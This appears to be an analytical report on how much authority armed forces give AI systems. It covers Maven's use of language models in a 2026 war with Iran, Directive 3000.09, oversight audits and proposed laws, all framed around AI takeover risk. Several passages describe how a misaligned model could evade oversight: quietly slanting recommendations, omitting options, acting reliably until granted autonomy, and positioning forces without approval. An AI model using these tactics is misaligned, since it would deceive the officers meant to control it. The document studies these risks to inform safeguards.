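*Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that experts expected faster computers and better links between machines to push people "inevitably" into supervisory roles, especially once armies used swarms. The arithmetic of fan-out shows only that one person can't closely manage a large fleet. An army can respond in several ways, which differ greatly in how much authority they give a machine.

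The army could assign more people to review proposals. Suppose a swarm proposes an attack every ten seconds and each review takes 15. After an hour, one officer has reviewed 240 of 360 proposals, and the next proposal to arrive will wait half an hour. With a second officer, there is hardly any queue. Adding people transfers no authority to software, and the Pentagon has taken some steps in this direction. Vincent reports that Project Agincourt planned to give the services direction on robotics careers by 4 December, and the US Army already has a speciality that lets warrant officers keep and pass on robotics skills. But adding people can't solve every problem. If 1,000 proposals arrived together and each needed an answer within a minute, an army would need about 250 reviewers, all with good information and a working link to the drones.

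An officer could also approve attacks in groups. How much authority this gives the software depends on how he defines the group. If he looks at ten tanks on a screen and approves them together, he has chosen all ten, though perhaps less carefully than he would have one by one. If he approves "the armoured vehicles in this valley", he is in much the same position as the brigade that sent a swarm after a tank formation, and the software has engagement authority within the valley.

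Under approval by exception, the software attacks unless a person objects in time, as Patriot does in automatic mode. This transfers engagement authority to the software and leaves the person only a veto, which can provide very little control when many attacks start at once. If 100 attacks begin their countdown together and the operator has 60 seconds to object, she can review only four of them for 15 seconds each. The other 96 will go ahead unless she stops them without review. She must also still follow events. When Cummings and Mitchell simulated a highly automated system of this kind, the delay before operators grasped the situation cut the predicted number of drones one operator could control by 36%.

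In a more cautious version, software handles the routine cases and holds the doubtful ones for a human. This would protect civilians better if the software were good at identifying doubtful cases. It would offer little protection against a misaligned system, because that system would decide which cases to treat as routine.

Finally, an army could let software assign the missions. The OFFSET software did this in a limited way when it picked vehicles for a tactic the commander had ordered, and few people would call that a transfer of command. But suppose two officers each ask for 40 drones and only 50 are available. Software that decides whose request comes first is setting priorities, which is a commander's job. If it also decides which areas need watching and where to keep the reserve, it has tasking authority, even if a human still approves every shot.

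An army that worried mainly about killing the wrong people would probably let software move the drones and use its scarce operators to approve attacks. This is a sensible way to protect civilians, but it could also lead the army to hand over tasking authority without considering it dangerous. A misaligned system could then choose where to put weapons, though it would still have to deceive or bypass the people who approve attacks. The system would therefore have to be unable to attack without their approval, and they would need to know why the drones were there.

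## Are the military roles of language models still narrow, occasional and supervised?

Software that assigns missions has to read reports, weigh requests and draft orders. Large language models are better suited to this work than to steering a drone, and American commanders used them in a war in 2026. Their use in that war is a first test of the sceptics' prediction that machine roles will stay narrow, occasional and supervised. A role is narrow if the model does one kind of task, occasional if its use ends when an operation does, and supervised if the person who approves the model's proposals has enough time and knowledge to refuse them.

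### What the models did in the war with Iran

The main system is the Maven Smart System, a map-based command program that Palantir built for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an attempt to find objects in drone video. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how officers use it to carry out an attack. Image-recognition models search live video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. An officer picks one, and the program ranks the available aircraft and other weapons by time, distance and fuel. The officer chooses a weapon, orders the attack and watches the result on the same screen. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine programs.

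Language models help officers interpret what the image models find. They answer questions in ordinary English, look for patterns in thousands of detections, suggest what an enemy intends and propose courses of action. An anonymous official at the agency that produced Maven's image models claimed that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. No published measurements confirm either number.

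American officials have confirmed some of these uses. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in May that Maven and a related data platform had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets. In June he said in a sworn court statement that Maven was using a version of Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI. He also credited Maven's "frontier workflows" with enabling attacks on 2,000 targets in 96 hours, as Gungor (2026) reports in *Pentagon reveals Musk’s Grok AI used in Iran war*.

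Stanley made that statement to defend xAI against a lawsuit that threatened the power supply of its data centre, so he had a reason to stress how much the armed forces needed Grok. As IBTimes UK's *US Reportedly Dropped '2,000 Munitions at 2,000 Distinct Targets' in Iran* points out, he did not explain whether Grok listed targets, ranked them or merely processed intelligence. CSIS names only Anthropic's Claude as a model that powered Maven's language tools, so Grok may have come into use after the 96 hours that Stanley described.

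The government acknowledged in March that it was still using Claude for the war, according to Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*. The *Washington Post* reported that the Pentagon had used Claude and Maven to plan the attacks, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Claude had helped recommend targets. According to other reports, Claude was also used in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, early in the year.

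No official has confirmed that a language model proposed any particular target. On the first day of the war, an American strike hit a girls' school and killed more than 150 people. More than 120 House Democrats asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether AI had identified the school as a target, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Official Admits Musk AI Tool Grok Was Used*. Officials would not tell reporters whether Claude had been involved.

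### Are the roles narrow?

Outside Maven, the Pentagon offers language models to its whole workforce through the website GenAI.mil. Stanley counted 1.2 million users and more than 60,000 agents, programs that use a model to carry out several steps by themselves. His examples were agents that search federal law or explain the law of armed conflict. Most of the others probably also do office work unrelated to weapons.

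The Pentagon also wants agents closer to the fighting. In January 2026 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, set up seven "pace-setting projects" in its AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). One, Swarm Forge, tests new ways of fighting with AI, including semi-autonomous swarms. Another, Agent Network, develops agents for battle management, from campaign planning to carrying out the kill chain. The Pentagon launched it in June with its commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. One such tool should give commanders new target options "within seconds", Tucker (2026) reports in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*.

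An agent that planned a campaign and then issued the orders for it would have tasking authority. Officials have not announced that agents will do this. They told MeriTalk that the agents would support planning and "predictive targeting" under human supervision. But a single software permission may be all that separates drafting an order from sending it, much as settings and orders may determine whether an Altius drone waits for approval.

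The models' work is therefore no longer narrow, though their power over weapons still is. No public evidence shows a language model with permission to fire a weapon or assign a mission, and sceptics can fairly reply that such permission was what they cared about. But the arrangement that Annett and Giordano recommend relies on treating each function separately and keeping a human check on targeting. If one model summarises the intelligence, proposes the target and explains why it matters, a mistake in the summary will probably look well supported to the officer checking the target, because all three pieces of evidence came from the same model.

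### Are they occasional?

Maven had about 20,000 users in May 2025 and, by Stanley's count, more than 50,000 a year later. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which means it is approved and has its own place in the Pentagon's budget. The Pentagon then requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system for 2027. Stanley said the remaining problem was how to extend such tools to three million people.

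Military use of language models is no longer occasional, at least in the United States. Using a model every day does not give it standing authority, just as consulting a map every day gives the map none. But daily use does remove one obstacle for a misaligned system waiting for an opportunity, because nobody has to grant it access again before each operation.

Stanley also plans to put small data centres on trucks and ships, where models could keep working without a connection to headquarters. This would make it harder for headquarters to shut off a faulty model everywhere at once, but it would also make it harder for copies of a misaligned model to coordinate, and the crew could still cut the power.

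### Could the Pentagon remove a model?

The Pentagon has already removed one model, Anthropic's Claude, from Maven after a dispute with the company. Claude was the first frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. When the two sides renegotiated their contract, the Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The talks collapsed in late February, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. On 3 March Hegseth named Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let the Pentagon bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for it.

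Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the first of the two designations against Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for speaking publicly. Her permanent injunction still applies, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one, holding that the law behind it doesn't require malicious intent.

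Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says such requests are generally unlikely to succeed but gives this one a better chance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant it. The request was still pending on 20 November, so the second designation remained in force.

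The Pentagon appears to want language models to help run battles. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Those limits are broader than the two bans Anthropic defended. The Pentagon's demand for any lawful use doesn't prove that it planned to let Claude fire weapons, since a buyer may object on principle to a supplier's veto.

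The episode matters for takeover risk mainly because the removal took so long. The Pentagon went on using Claude in the war after breaking with its maker, because no other model was ready on the classified networks. Michael said the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that adding other models took a lot of work. By 20 November he could say the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities". In an emergency, officers could presumably have cut Claude's access within minutes if they had been willing to lose its tools. They might be much less willing in the middle of a campaign, especially if the evidence against the model was ambiguous.

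The Pentagon now intends to use several suppliers. If it spreads the work among unrelated models, a fault in one model's training will affect less of that work. The protection will be much weaker if every headquarters chooses the same model.

The appeals court's reasoning also bears on whether models would provide the same check that soldiers do when they refuse orders. The government had shown that Claude once declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and it feared that people could die if the model refused during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges found this fear reasonable. Suppliers now have a commercial reason to sell models that never refuse. Such a model might be easier to shut down, but it would also be more useful to people attempting a coup.

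### How long could anyone look at a target?

Officials describe all these uses as supervised. How closely anyone could supervise them depends partly on the pace of the attacks. According to CSIS, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about ten times what had been possible before. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a single reviewer who never slept would have had about 86 seconds for each target. Twenty reviewers working round the clock would have had:

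20 × 86,400 / 1,000 = 1,728 seconds ≈ 29 minutes

If the twenty took turns in eight-hour shifts, the time would fall to just under 10 minutes.

The Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed the Iranian targets, but 20 is a plausible size for one team. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in a US Army corps used Maven to match the performance of the best targeting team of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 people.

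Much of the work that disappeared was clerical. Drew Cukor, the first director of Project Maven, recalled that people once spent 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. At that ratio, 2,000 staff would do as much analysis as 60 people who did nothing else. Twenty people could do at most a third of that, even if software gathered all their data. This is only an illustration, because Cukor was not talking about the 2003 team. But if he was roughly right, the smaller team either analysed each target less or left some of the analysis to software.

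The figure of 86 seconds is also a rough guide because an air force that opens a war it has prepared for mostly attacks targets that its staff studied weeks or months earlier. Lawyers and analysts may have spent days on a headquarters building that a missile hit in the first hour. The number of attacks in a day therefore measures how fast the forces fired, which can be much faster than staff chose the targets. Maven may also have contributed little to some attacks, perhaps only a suggestion about which aircraft to send.

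A building's use can change after an analyst approves it as a target, so somebody has to check again just before the attack. On a day with 1,000 targets, this last check is the one most likely to be done poorly.

The first day was also exceptional. If American forces had spread their 13,000 targets evenly over the 75 days before Stanley testified, they would have struck about 170 a day, giving twenty reviewers more than two and a half hours for each target. The later targets probably included more launchers and vehicles that nobody had studied beforehand, so decisions might have been more hurried on a slower day. Stanley told Congress that Maven had cut targeting "from days into seconds", but he did not specify which steps. Officers could still take an hour to choose if he meant only that software produces options in seconds, but they could not have reviewed targets properly if he meant the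 whole decision.

### What is an approval worth?

Even a reviewer with 29 minutes may simply agree with the computer. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice over other evidence. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested it with a simulated flight task in which some participants had a computer aid that was usually right and others had none. When the aid failed to alert participants to an event, they missed it more often than those without the aid did. They also followed the aid's wrong recommendations when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

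In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance on the advice also depended on the difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be.

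The survey respondents were ordinary adults, with no lives at stake and no commander to answer to. Trained officers might do better, as American sailors did when the Navy taught them to doubt Aegis. But the result suggests that brief training could lead sceptics to trust the machine too much. By Stanley's figures, the Pentagon had trained about 30,000 of GenAI.mil's 1.2 million users, or one in forty. Some of the rest will have learned about AI elsewhere.

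The best-known wartime evidence comes from Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Yuval Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on interviews with six intelligence officers about the system of that name. They said it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army approved its wide use after a sample check found it right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The officers' main check was often whether the target was a man.

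The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict who might be one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts examine each target independently. The six officers were anonymous and nobody has published the system's logs, so outsiders can't settle the matter. But the officers' accounts are similar, which makes them hard to dismiss, and the army's description would be compatible with them if analysts had treated a match in the database as a decision.

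Lavender, which was not a language model, is evidence of how officers act when they have a long list of targets and strong pressure to attack. Officers using Maven could face the same conditions. Language models may make the problem worse because they can give a fluent explanation for a bad recommendation, and officers might then be less likely to ask where it came from than if they saw only a score.

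### Is advice a kind of authority?

Sceptics can reasonably reply that giving advice is different from having authority. Commanders have always received more advice than they could use, much of it poor, and their staffs exist partly to reject it. A planning officer whose suggestions keep failing loses influence, and so can software. Many people at a headquarters also examine the same target for different reasons, so the lawyer may object to something that the intelligence officer missed.

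Even weak checking could defeat a system that needed many steps to seize power. Suppose a misaligned model had to slip twenty slanted recommendations past its users, and each had only a 10% chance of being caught. If the chances were independent, people would catch at least one with a probability of:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

That is a serious obstacle to taking over by advice alone, but it is weaker than it looks from the arithmetic alone, because whoever caught the slanted recommendation would also have to realise that the slant was deliberate. Language models make plenty of ordinary mistakes, so an officer would probably correct the recommendation and carry on.

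Officers can also discard bad advice more easily when it is visibly bad, and a misaligned model could slant its recommendations only on the few occasions that mattered to its goals. It could also leave out options. An officer can reject any of the four aircraft that Maven ranks for an attack, but he may never find out if it omitted a suitable fifth.

The models' effective authority therefore depends largely on how often officers overrule them and whether they do so for good reasons. The Pentagon has published no figures on this for Maven. Without them, it remains unproven whether officers supervise the system well or merely rubber-stamp its proposals.

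The military roles of language models are no longer narrow or occasional. They are still supervised, but the public evidence supports this only in a formal sense, and some officers already expect to relax the supervision. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) reports that the Army has asked contractors for an agent that would attack enemy networks with "minimal human oversight", although nobody outside the project knows whether a working version exists. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who runs the Army's cyber command, said in October that a human was in the loop for all its agents' work "right now". MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that his staff watch the agents daily and let them do more on their own as they prove reliable. This is a sensible way to manage an agent that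 is honest but makes mistakes, but it would reward a misaligned agent for behaving well until it had the freedom it needed.

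## Do military institutions and laws hold authority back?

If an army lets an AI agent work with less supervision and something goes wrong, it can't court-martial the agent, so the people who switched it on have to answer for it. People who hold authority therefore have strong reasons to keep it, even if machines are capable of command. This is the sceptics' best argument that armed forces won't give AI enough standing authority to make a takeover possible.

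### Why officers might refuse to delegate

Fear of blame is the most personal of these reasons. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official who said in June 2026 that responsibility for using an AI tool lawfully lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The Army took a similar view when a board of inquiry recommended a reprimand over the Patriot that shot down an F-18, even though the launcher had fired automatically. Officers who know of such cases have good reason to hesitate before switching on a machine whose mistakes they can't predict.

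Senior commanders also have a professional reason to keep tasking authority, because deciding where forces go is much of their job. A general might let software choose when to fire long before he let it choose next week's missions. If so, commanders will guard most closely the power that a takeover would most require. This is probably the sceptics' strongest argument, but commanders can lose tasking authority in small pieces, for instance when software decides which of two officers gets the last forty drones.

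The services protect their own roles too. The careers of pilots, gunners and intelligence officers depend on people doing the work, and each service has a budget it can use to defend those careers. The services would keep most of the money for buying equipment even under Project Agincourt, the effort to build an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. But the services are also creating careers that depend on autonomous machines. On 1 October 2026 the acting Army Secretary, Adam Telle, ordered a new Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, autonomous units in fields from aviation to engineering, and more jobs in robotics. The people in those jobs will presumably want more robots, as long as the robots still need operators.

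Officers may also distrust systems they can't predict. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes Admiral Frank Bradley, who runs American special forces, as saying that troops "have to be very careful" about how they bring AI into the use of lethal force. One admiral's remark can't show what most officers think, and the 9,000 people Horowitz and Kahn surveyed were ordinary adults. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for "responsible AI" offers some indirect evidence. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the plan was meant to speed up adoption by building trust and overcoming hesitation, which suggests that officials had seen some hesitation. But distrust can fade quickly, as it did once Patriot seemed to have worked in the Gulf War.

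Military lawyers add two requirements from the law of war. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military targets, not civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Suppose two enemy soldiers are firing from the roof of a block of flats with thirty people inside. Software could estimate how many of the thirty a bomb would kill, but whether that number is excessive depends on how much the two soldiers affect the battle. They might be pinning down a whole company, or be no threat to anyone by nightfall. There is no agreed formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, so a lawyer will want a commander to make the judgement and be able to explain it.

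These rules constrain attacks more than command, so they are a strong barrier to engagement authority but a weak one to tasking authority. If software moves forty drones to a field beside a data centre, it has not attacked anyone, so no lawyer has to assess whether the move was proportionate.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. A few months earlier, the Defense Science Board had urged the Pentagon to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", according to the Federation of American Scientists. The directive was partly a response to fear of accidents. It defined an "unintended engagement" as one that damages people or things the operators never meant to attack, and its list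 of possible causes included jamming and enemy decoys. The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023, but Garamone (2023) wrote in an official news article, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that its core had not changed.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each shot. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The official quoted by NOTUS therefore overstated the rule by claiming that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop".

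Under the directive, three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before it enters formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A second review takes place before the armed forces field the weapon, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. Among other things, the reviewers check that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commanders intended, and will otherwise stop or request instructions. Before fielding, they also need evidence from realistic tests, clear procedures for turning functions on and off, and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

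The directive also covers changes to existing weapons. If a software update let a drone with terminal guidance choose its own targets, the drone would normally need a senior review. Commanders in the field may not avoid the review by modifying a weapon themselves or using it in a way that would have required one. A unit therefore isn't allowed to give a drone like the Altius more authority by changing its settings, but enforcing this depends on someone noticing what an update has done.

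### What the directive leaves out

Many weapons are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous ones. Drones with terminal guidance count as semi-autonomous as long as an operator picks the target or a "specific target group". A particular formation of tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not, so a drone that searched for any tank of a certain model would need review. A brigade that sent a swarm after one formation could argue that the swarm needed no review, even if the tanks scattered and the swarm had to judge which ones had belonged to the formation.

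Supervised weapons are also exempt if they shoot at objects to defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones. The weapon may be some distance from the base it protects if a network connects them. It is unclear whether all of Golden Dome would qualify, because the exemption covers "installations with personnel" and Golden Dome would protect a whole country.

The more important gap for takeover risk is that the directive applies only to weapon systems, so it excludes cyber tools and unarmed vehicles. It would probably not cover the US Army's planned agent for attacking enemy networks. A planning agent that assigned missions to thousands of drones might also fall outside it, even if every drone had passed its own review. The wider definition of an autonomous weapon that CSIS favours would narrow this gap by covering targeting software.

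The directive also lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the senior review in "cases of urgent military need", at the request of any of the four officials involved in the reviews. It does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. The general requirement to design weapons to allow human judgement would still apply, but three senior officials would no longer have to confirm that a weapon met it.

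A provision described in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, would require the Secretary of Defense to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days, giving its reason and expected duration. This would make a permanent waiver harder to hide, but an armed force could still use the weapon before Congress heard about it.

### Has the Pentagon rewritten the directive?

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the 2023 directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it and told him to review the directive every year after that. There appears to be no public report that the Pentagon has issued the new version. No official has publicly confirmed that it missed the deadline either, so it may have finished the update without announcing it. The 2023 text is the latest available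 to outsiders, who cannot yet say what has changed.

The order gives some clues about what the update might contain. It mainly aims to speed up adoption, and it blames earlier governments for "undue bureaucracy". But it also requires the updated directive to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command", which it defines as a succession of individuals. Sceptics could fairly read this as leaving no place in the chain for a machine, but it would be weak protection by itself because software could draft every military order that those individuals sign.

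Another part of the order requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or alter it significantly without the government's knowledge and approval. This would stop a supplier from withdrawing its model in the middle of a war, a fear that also figured in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. It would also help if a misaligned system inside a developer tried to send the armed forces a tampered update. The drawback is that a developer who discovered that its model was misaligned could not switch it off without first convincing officials, possibly during a campaign in which they badly needed the model.

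A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. He worried that a hurried update could shorten testing or weaken commanders' ability to use their judgement, and asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce those risks. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the previous update as a Pentagon official and ran the survey with Kahn, was less concerned. He told NOTUS that he trusts the armed forces to put reliability first when they field weapons. That is reasonable for malfunctions, which no commander wants, but less reassuring for a misaligned system, which might be very reliable until it acted on its own goals.

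### Who checks that anyone follows the rules?

On 14 October 2026, the GAO reported on whether the Pentagon follows the six tenets for responsible AI set out in a 2021 memo. The tenets include oversight, testing and continuous monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who led the work, called the document "a memo, right, at the end of the day" and said its tenets are understood to be important but are not binding rules.

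The auditors surveyed ten officials, each about one AI project. The projects included tools that identify targets automatically, process surveillance and improve tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, reports that six officials had identified risks in using their projects in operations. Four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) goes further, reporting that the four said none of the requirements matched the tenets. Three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment.

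Ten projects are a small share of the 378 the Pentagon had reported by February, so these answers can't show how common the problems are. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and most of the ten had taken at least first steps to apply the tenets. An official who doesn't know about monitoring may also have a colleague who does. Still, the uncertainty about monitoring matters most for takeover risk, because a misaligned model might pass every test before deployment, and the people monitoring it afterwards would then be best placed to catch it.

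The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation of their office. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 efforts in the 2022 plan were still incomplete in April. A council meant to share solutions across the department did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. During that gap, four parts of the Pentagon ran into problems that the council might have eased. The services carry out most of the plan, so the division does not inspect every project itself, but three people could still give each of the 378 projects very little attention.

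The Pentagon accepted both of the GAO's recommendations, to give the council a formal charter and to address the staff shortage. It had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after the report came out. Its leaders had given little sign that they considered the matter urgent. In a January speech, Hegseth complained about slow staffing and committees, and said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". By "imperfect alignment" he may have meant disagreement among offices rather than AI with the wrong aims, but in either case he was putting speed ahead of checking.

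These findings weaken part of the sceptics' case, because command responsibility restrains people only if they know who is responsible. Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, told a hearing in May 2025 that the Pentagon often has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". The sceptics' case also depends on how far individual officers hold back because they fear blame, which the GAO did not measure. That restraint could survive even if the oversight office closed.

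### The limits in the 2027 defence bill

The directive is an internal policy that a deputy secretary signed and a successor can rewrite. A law would be harder to relax. In the summer of 2026, a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons as part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported. According to NOTUS, the bill would forbid the armed forces to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", or to let AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. It would also turn some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress.

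The bill's limit on planning attacks goes further than the directive, which covers weapons but not planning software. That makes it the proposal most relevant to tasking authority. But the bill repeats the directive's phrase without defining how much judgement is appropriate. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a target has exercised some judgement, and a court or auditor would have no standard for deciding that it was too little.

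Some who want limits doubt that a detailed law would work. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, expects any policy on AI to be out of date within six months, and wants Congress to consider what America's adversaries are building. His objection applies more to technical rules than to a rule about who decides. A law requiring a human to assign missions would not become obsolete when a better model appeared, though it might become harder to obey. Horowitz supports legislation that puts a human at the centre of decisions to use force.

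The same bill would also encourage the use of autonomous machines. Section 917 would authorise a robotics command with its own budget line and career fields, much like the one Hegseth wants. Vincent reported that Hegseth's command requires legislation, but the National Law Review says the president could create it under an existing law and might need Congress only for some of its budget powers. Either way, its officers would have a professional interest in autonomous weapons, which could weaken resistance from older branches.

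None of these provisions was law in mid-November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final bill, and called the bill's future uncertain. The largest dispute was over total defence spending, not AI. Senator Tim Kaine expected the bill and the defence budget to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Negotiators often drop provisions that only one chamber has approved.

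If this Congress fails to pass the bill, the next one will have to start again, with Democrats in control of both chambers after the November elections. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), Jack Reed is in line to chair the Senate's armed services committee from January 2027. In September, Reed and two other senators wrote that agencies seemed to have put faster adoption of AI ahead of effective governance, and he has called for clearer limits. He will probably try to revive the rules if they fail now, but the president could veto them.

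### Would a minimum decision time help?

One way to make "appropriate" measurable is to set a minimum time for a human to consider each attack. If the minimum were ten minutes per target, 21 reviewers each working an eight-hour shift could have met it even on the first day of the war with Iran, so the rule would require few staff for planned attacks. It would also leave a record of when an officer opened each target's file and when she approved it, which an inspector could check even without knowing how hard she thought about the target.

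Air defence would need an exemption from the rule, because a crew may have only seconds to decide. Attacks on mobile launchers that could leave within minutes might need one too. Officers under pressure would have an incentive to stretch both exemptions to other targets. An officer could also open 20 files together and approve them all ten minutes later, which would leave an average of 30 seconds for each, so the rule would have to count only the time spent on each target.

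Even a rule that worked as intended would slow down a misaligned system only when it needed approval to attack, not when it positioned weapons beforehand. To cover positioning, the rule would also have to delay orders that assign missions, with longer delays for larger forces or more sensitive places. Making software wait an hour before moving a thousand drones would do little harm on most days, and would give somebody a chance to ask why the drones were being moved.

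### Do these barriers hold in war?

Most of the formal barriers operate before a war starts. Senior officials review weapons during development and before fielding, so forces enter a war with the weapons already approved. If commanders then want something more autonomous, one official can waive the review. War also changes the fear of blame. A captain who expects to lose her ship within minutes has more to fear from the enemy than from a board of inquiry, and her superiors may later blame her for holding back.

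Ukraine is the best recent test of whether rules hold back authority, because it is fighting for survival. If Kokhanovskyy and Fedorov are right, Ukraine experimented with fully autonomous targeting despite its rules against it. The rules may still have kept the experiments small, since Ukraine has not said that it fields such weapons widely.

American experience is more mixed. The Air Force restrained Patriot missile batteries during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but American forces were winning and the decision did them little harm. The United States has not fought an enemy able to destroy much of its fleet since the directive first appeared in 2012. Nobody knows whether American officers would still insist on human approval in such a war, and their caution in easier wars is limited evidence that they would.

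Some reasons for restraint might grow stronger. Machines are more likely to hit their own side on a crowded battlefield, and soldiers who have seen that happen will not trust them for long. That distrust protects against weapons that make obvious mistakes, but not against a misaligned planning agent that has helped an army win.

Emergency measures can also outlast the emergency. If the Deputy Secretary waived the review for a new weapon in the first week of a war, the armed forces might build thousands and train their units to fight with them. The directive sets no end date for the waiver, so after the war an official would have to decide to take the weapon away from units that had come to rely on it.

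## Why did earlier forecasts of robotic armies fail?

People have predicted robotic armies for decades, and the machines have usually arrived late or not at all. A sceptic can use this record as a base rate (the share of similar past forecasts that came true) and discount today's predictions accordingly. But its value as evidence about military institutions depends on why each forecast failed. If officers refused to use a machine that worked, that is direct evidence that armed forces keep authority for people, but if the machine broke down or cost too much, nobody found out what officers would have done with a reliable, affordable one.

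### A third of the force

In 2000 the U.S. Congress set a goal that a third of the armed forces' deep-strike aircraft, which attack far behind enemy lines, would be uncrewed by 2010, and a third of their ground combat vehicles by 2015. Both goals were defined narrowly. The deep-strike fleet consisted of two types of stealth aircraft plus at least 30 new uncrewed ones, and the ground goal counted only vehicles the Army would buy through one programme, Future Combat Systems. Congress also asked for "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", so the armed forces could have met both goals with a human operator making every decision to fire.

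The Army's Future Combat Systems programme began in 2003. The GAO told Congress that the Army wanted to replace most of its combat equipment with crewed and uncrewed vehicles linked by an advanced network. According to the Lexington Institute's *Future Combat System*, the Army planned to deploy the first brigade in 2015 and fifteen by 2025. Within three years the Army's cost estimate rose from $92 billion to $160 billion, and outside estimates reached $300 billion. IEEE Spectrum's *US Army's Future Combat Systems Program Formally Terminated* also describes persistent software problems. Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled the crewed vehicles in 2009, saying they could not cope with threats such as roadside bombs. The Lexington Institute reports that the programme cost $19.9 billion, including termination fees, and never fielded a usable weapon.

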